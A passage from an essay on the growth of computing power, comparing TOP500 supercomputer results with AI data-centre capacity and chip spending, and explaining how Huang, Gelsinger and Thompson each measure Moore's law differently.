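LineShine is also evidence that GPUs are not the only processors still improving. Its peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic averages about 60 TFLOP/s per processor, compared with 33 for the ordinary units in Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia therefore chose to let its 64-bit speed stall.

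LineShine's HPL score is five times that of Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the list in November 2020. Some of that gain comes from using 1.4 times as much electricity. The rest comes from better technology, which made LineShine 3.5 times as efficient, a doubling every 3.3 years. Progress has been much slower on HPCG, a test that depends much more on moving data. Fugaku led it in 2020 with 16 PFLOP/s, and LineShine leads it now with 22. At that rate, the best score would double every 13 years.

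The TOP500 list is incomplete. China's national laboratories and a large American centre at the University of Illinois don't submit results, according to The Next Platform (2025), and AI companies leave much more computing off the list. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low number of new systems to AI data centres taking the new hardware. The TOP500's organisers also said that growth had shifted to "AI factories", according to a Network World report that 翁 cites.

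Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That many H100s would have a peak of about 1,500 EFLOP/s in FP16, roughly 90 times the best mixed-precision score on the TOP500 site, El Capitan's 16.7 EFLOP/s. Peak figures are always higher than measured ones, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. The TOP500 has therefore become a poor measure of total computing power, though it is still a good measure of public scientific computing.

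### Total AI computing power

Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is the fastest growth among the field-wide measures, and supporters of the original argument could fairly cite it against the claim that growth in total computing power has slowed. But this measure's growth has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for the H100.

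The growth rate splits into two parts:

growth in computing power sold = growth in performance per dollar × growth in spending

Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.68-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49). Measured in doublings, spending accounts for 57% of the 2.5-fold growth, compared with about three-quarters when the 2023 rush is included.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Buyers spent $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If that grew 1.68-fold every year, it would reach about $800 billion a quarter after five years, and the annual total would equal roughly a tenth of today's US economy. If spending stayed level and performance per dollar kept improving at its recent pace, the computing power sold would still grow by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

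### What Huang, Gelsinger and Thompson mean

The best-known public statements about Moore's law seem to contradict each other mainly because the speakers are measuring different things. Huang's "supercharged law" of 2018 was about speed. When he told reporters in September 2022 that Moore's law was dead, he was talking about performance per dollar. Gamers had complained about the prices of the new RTX 40 cards, and Huang replied that wafers had become much more expensive and that buyers should no longer expect chips to get cheaper over time. His answer also served to justify a price rise.

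Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said at a company conference the same month that Moore's law was "alive and well". Intel aimed to go from about 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by 2030. That requires doubling the count every 2.4 years, which is slower than the two years in Moore's law. Gelsinger later conceded that the actual pace was nearer three years. The goal also counts transistors per package, so Intel could meet part of it by joining more dies together. Intel was then trying to win customers for its factories, so it had a clear interest in sounding optimistic about manufacturing.

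Thompson, who does not sell chips, and the rest of the MIT group accept that GPU progress has outpaced Moore's law, and so largely grant premise 1. But they describe specialisation as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily", because designers can tailor a chip to a task only so far before further gains again depend on better transistors. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Thompson, Charles Leiserson and colleagues expected later gains to come from better software, better algorithms and simpler hardware. They warned that these gains would be uneven and reach some kinds of work long before others, whereas smaller transistors had sped up almost every program without any effort from its programmers.
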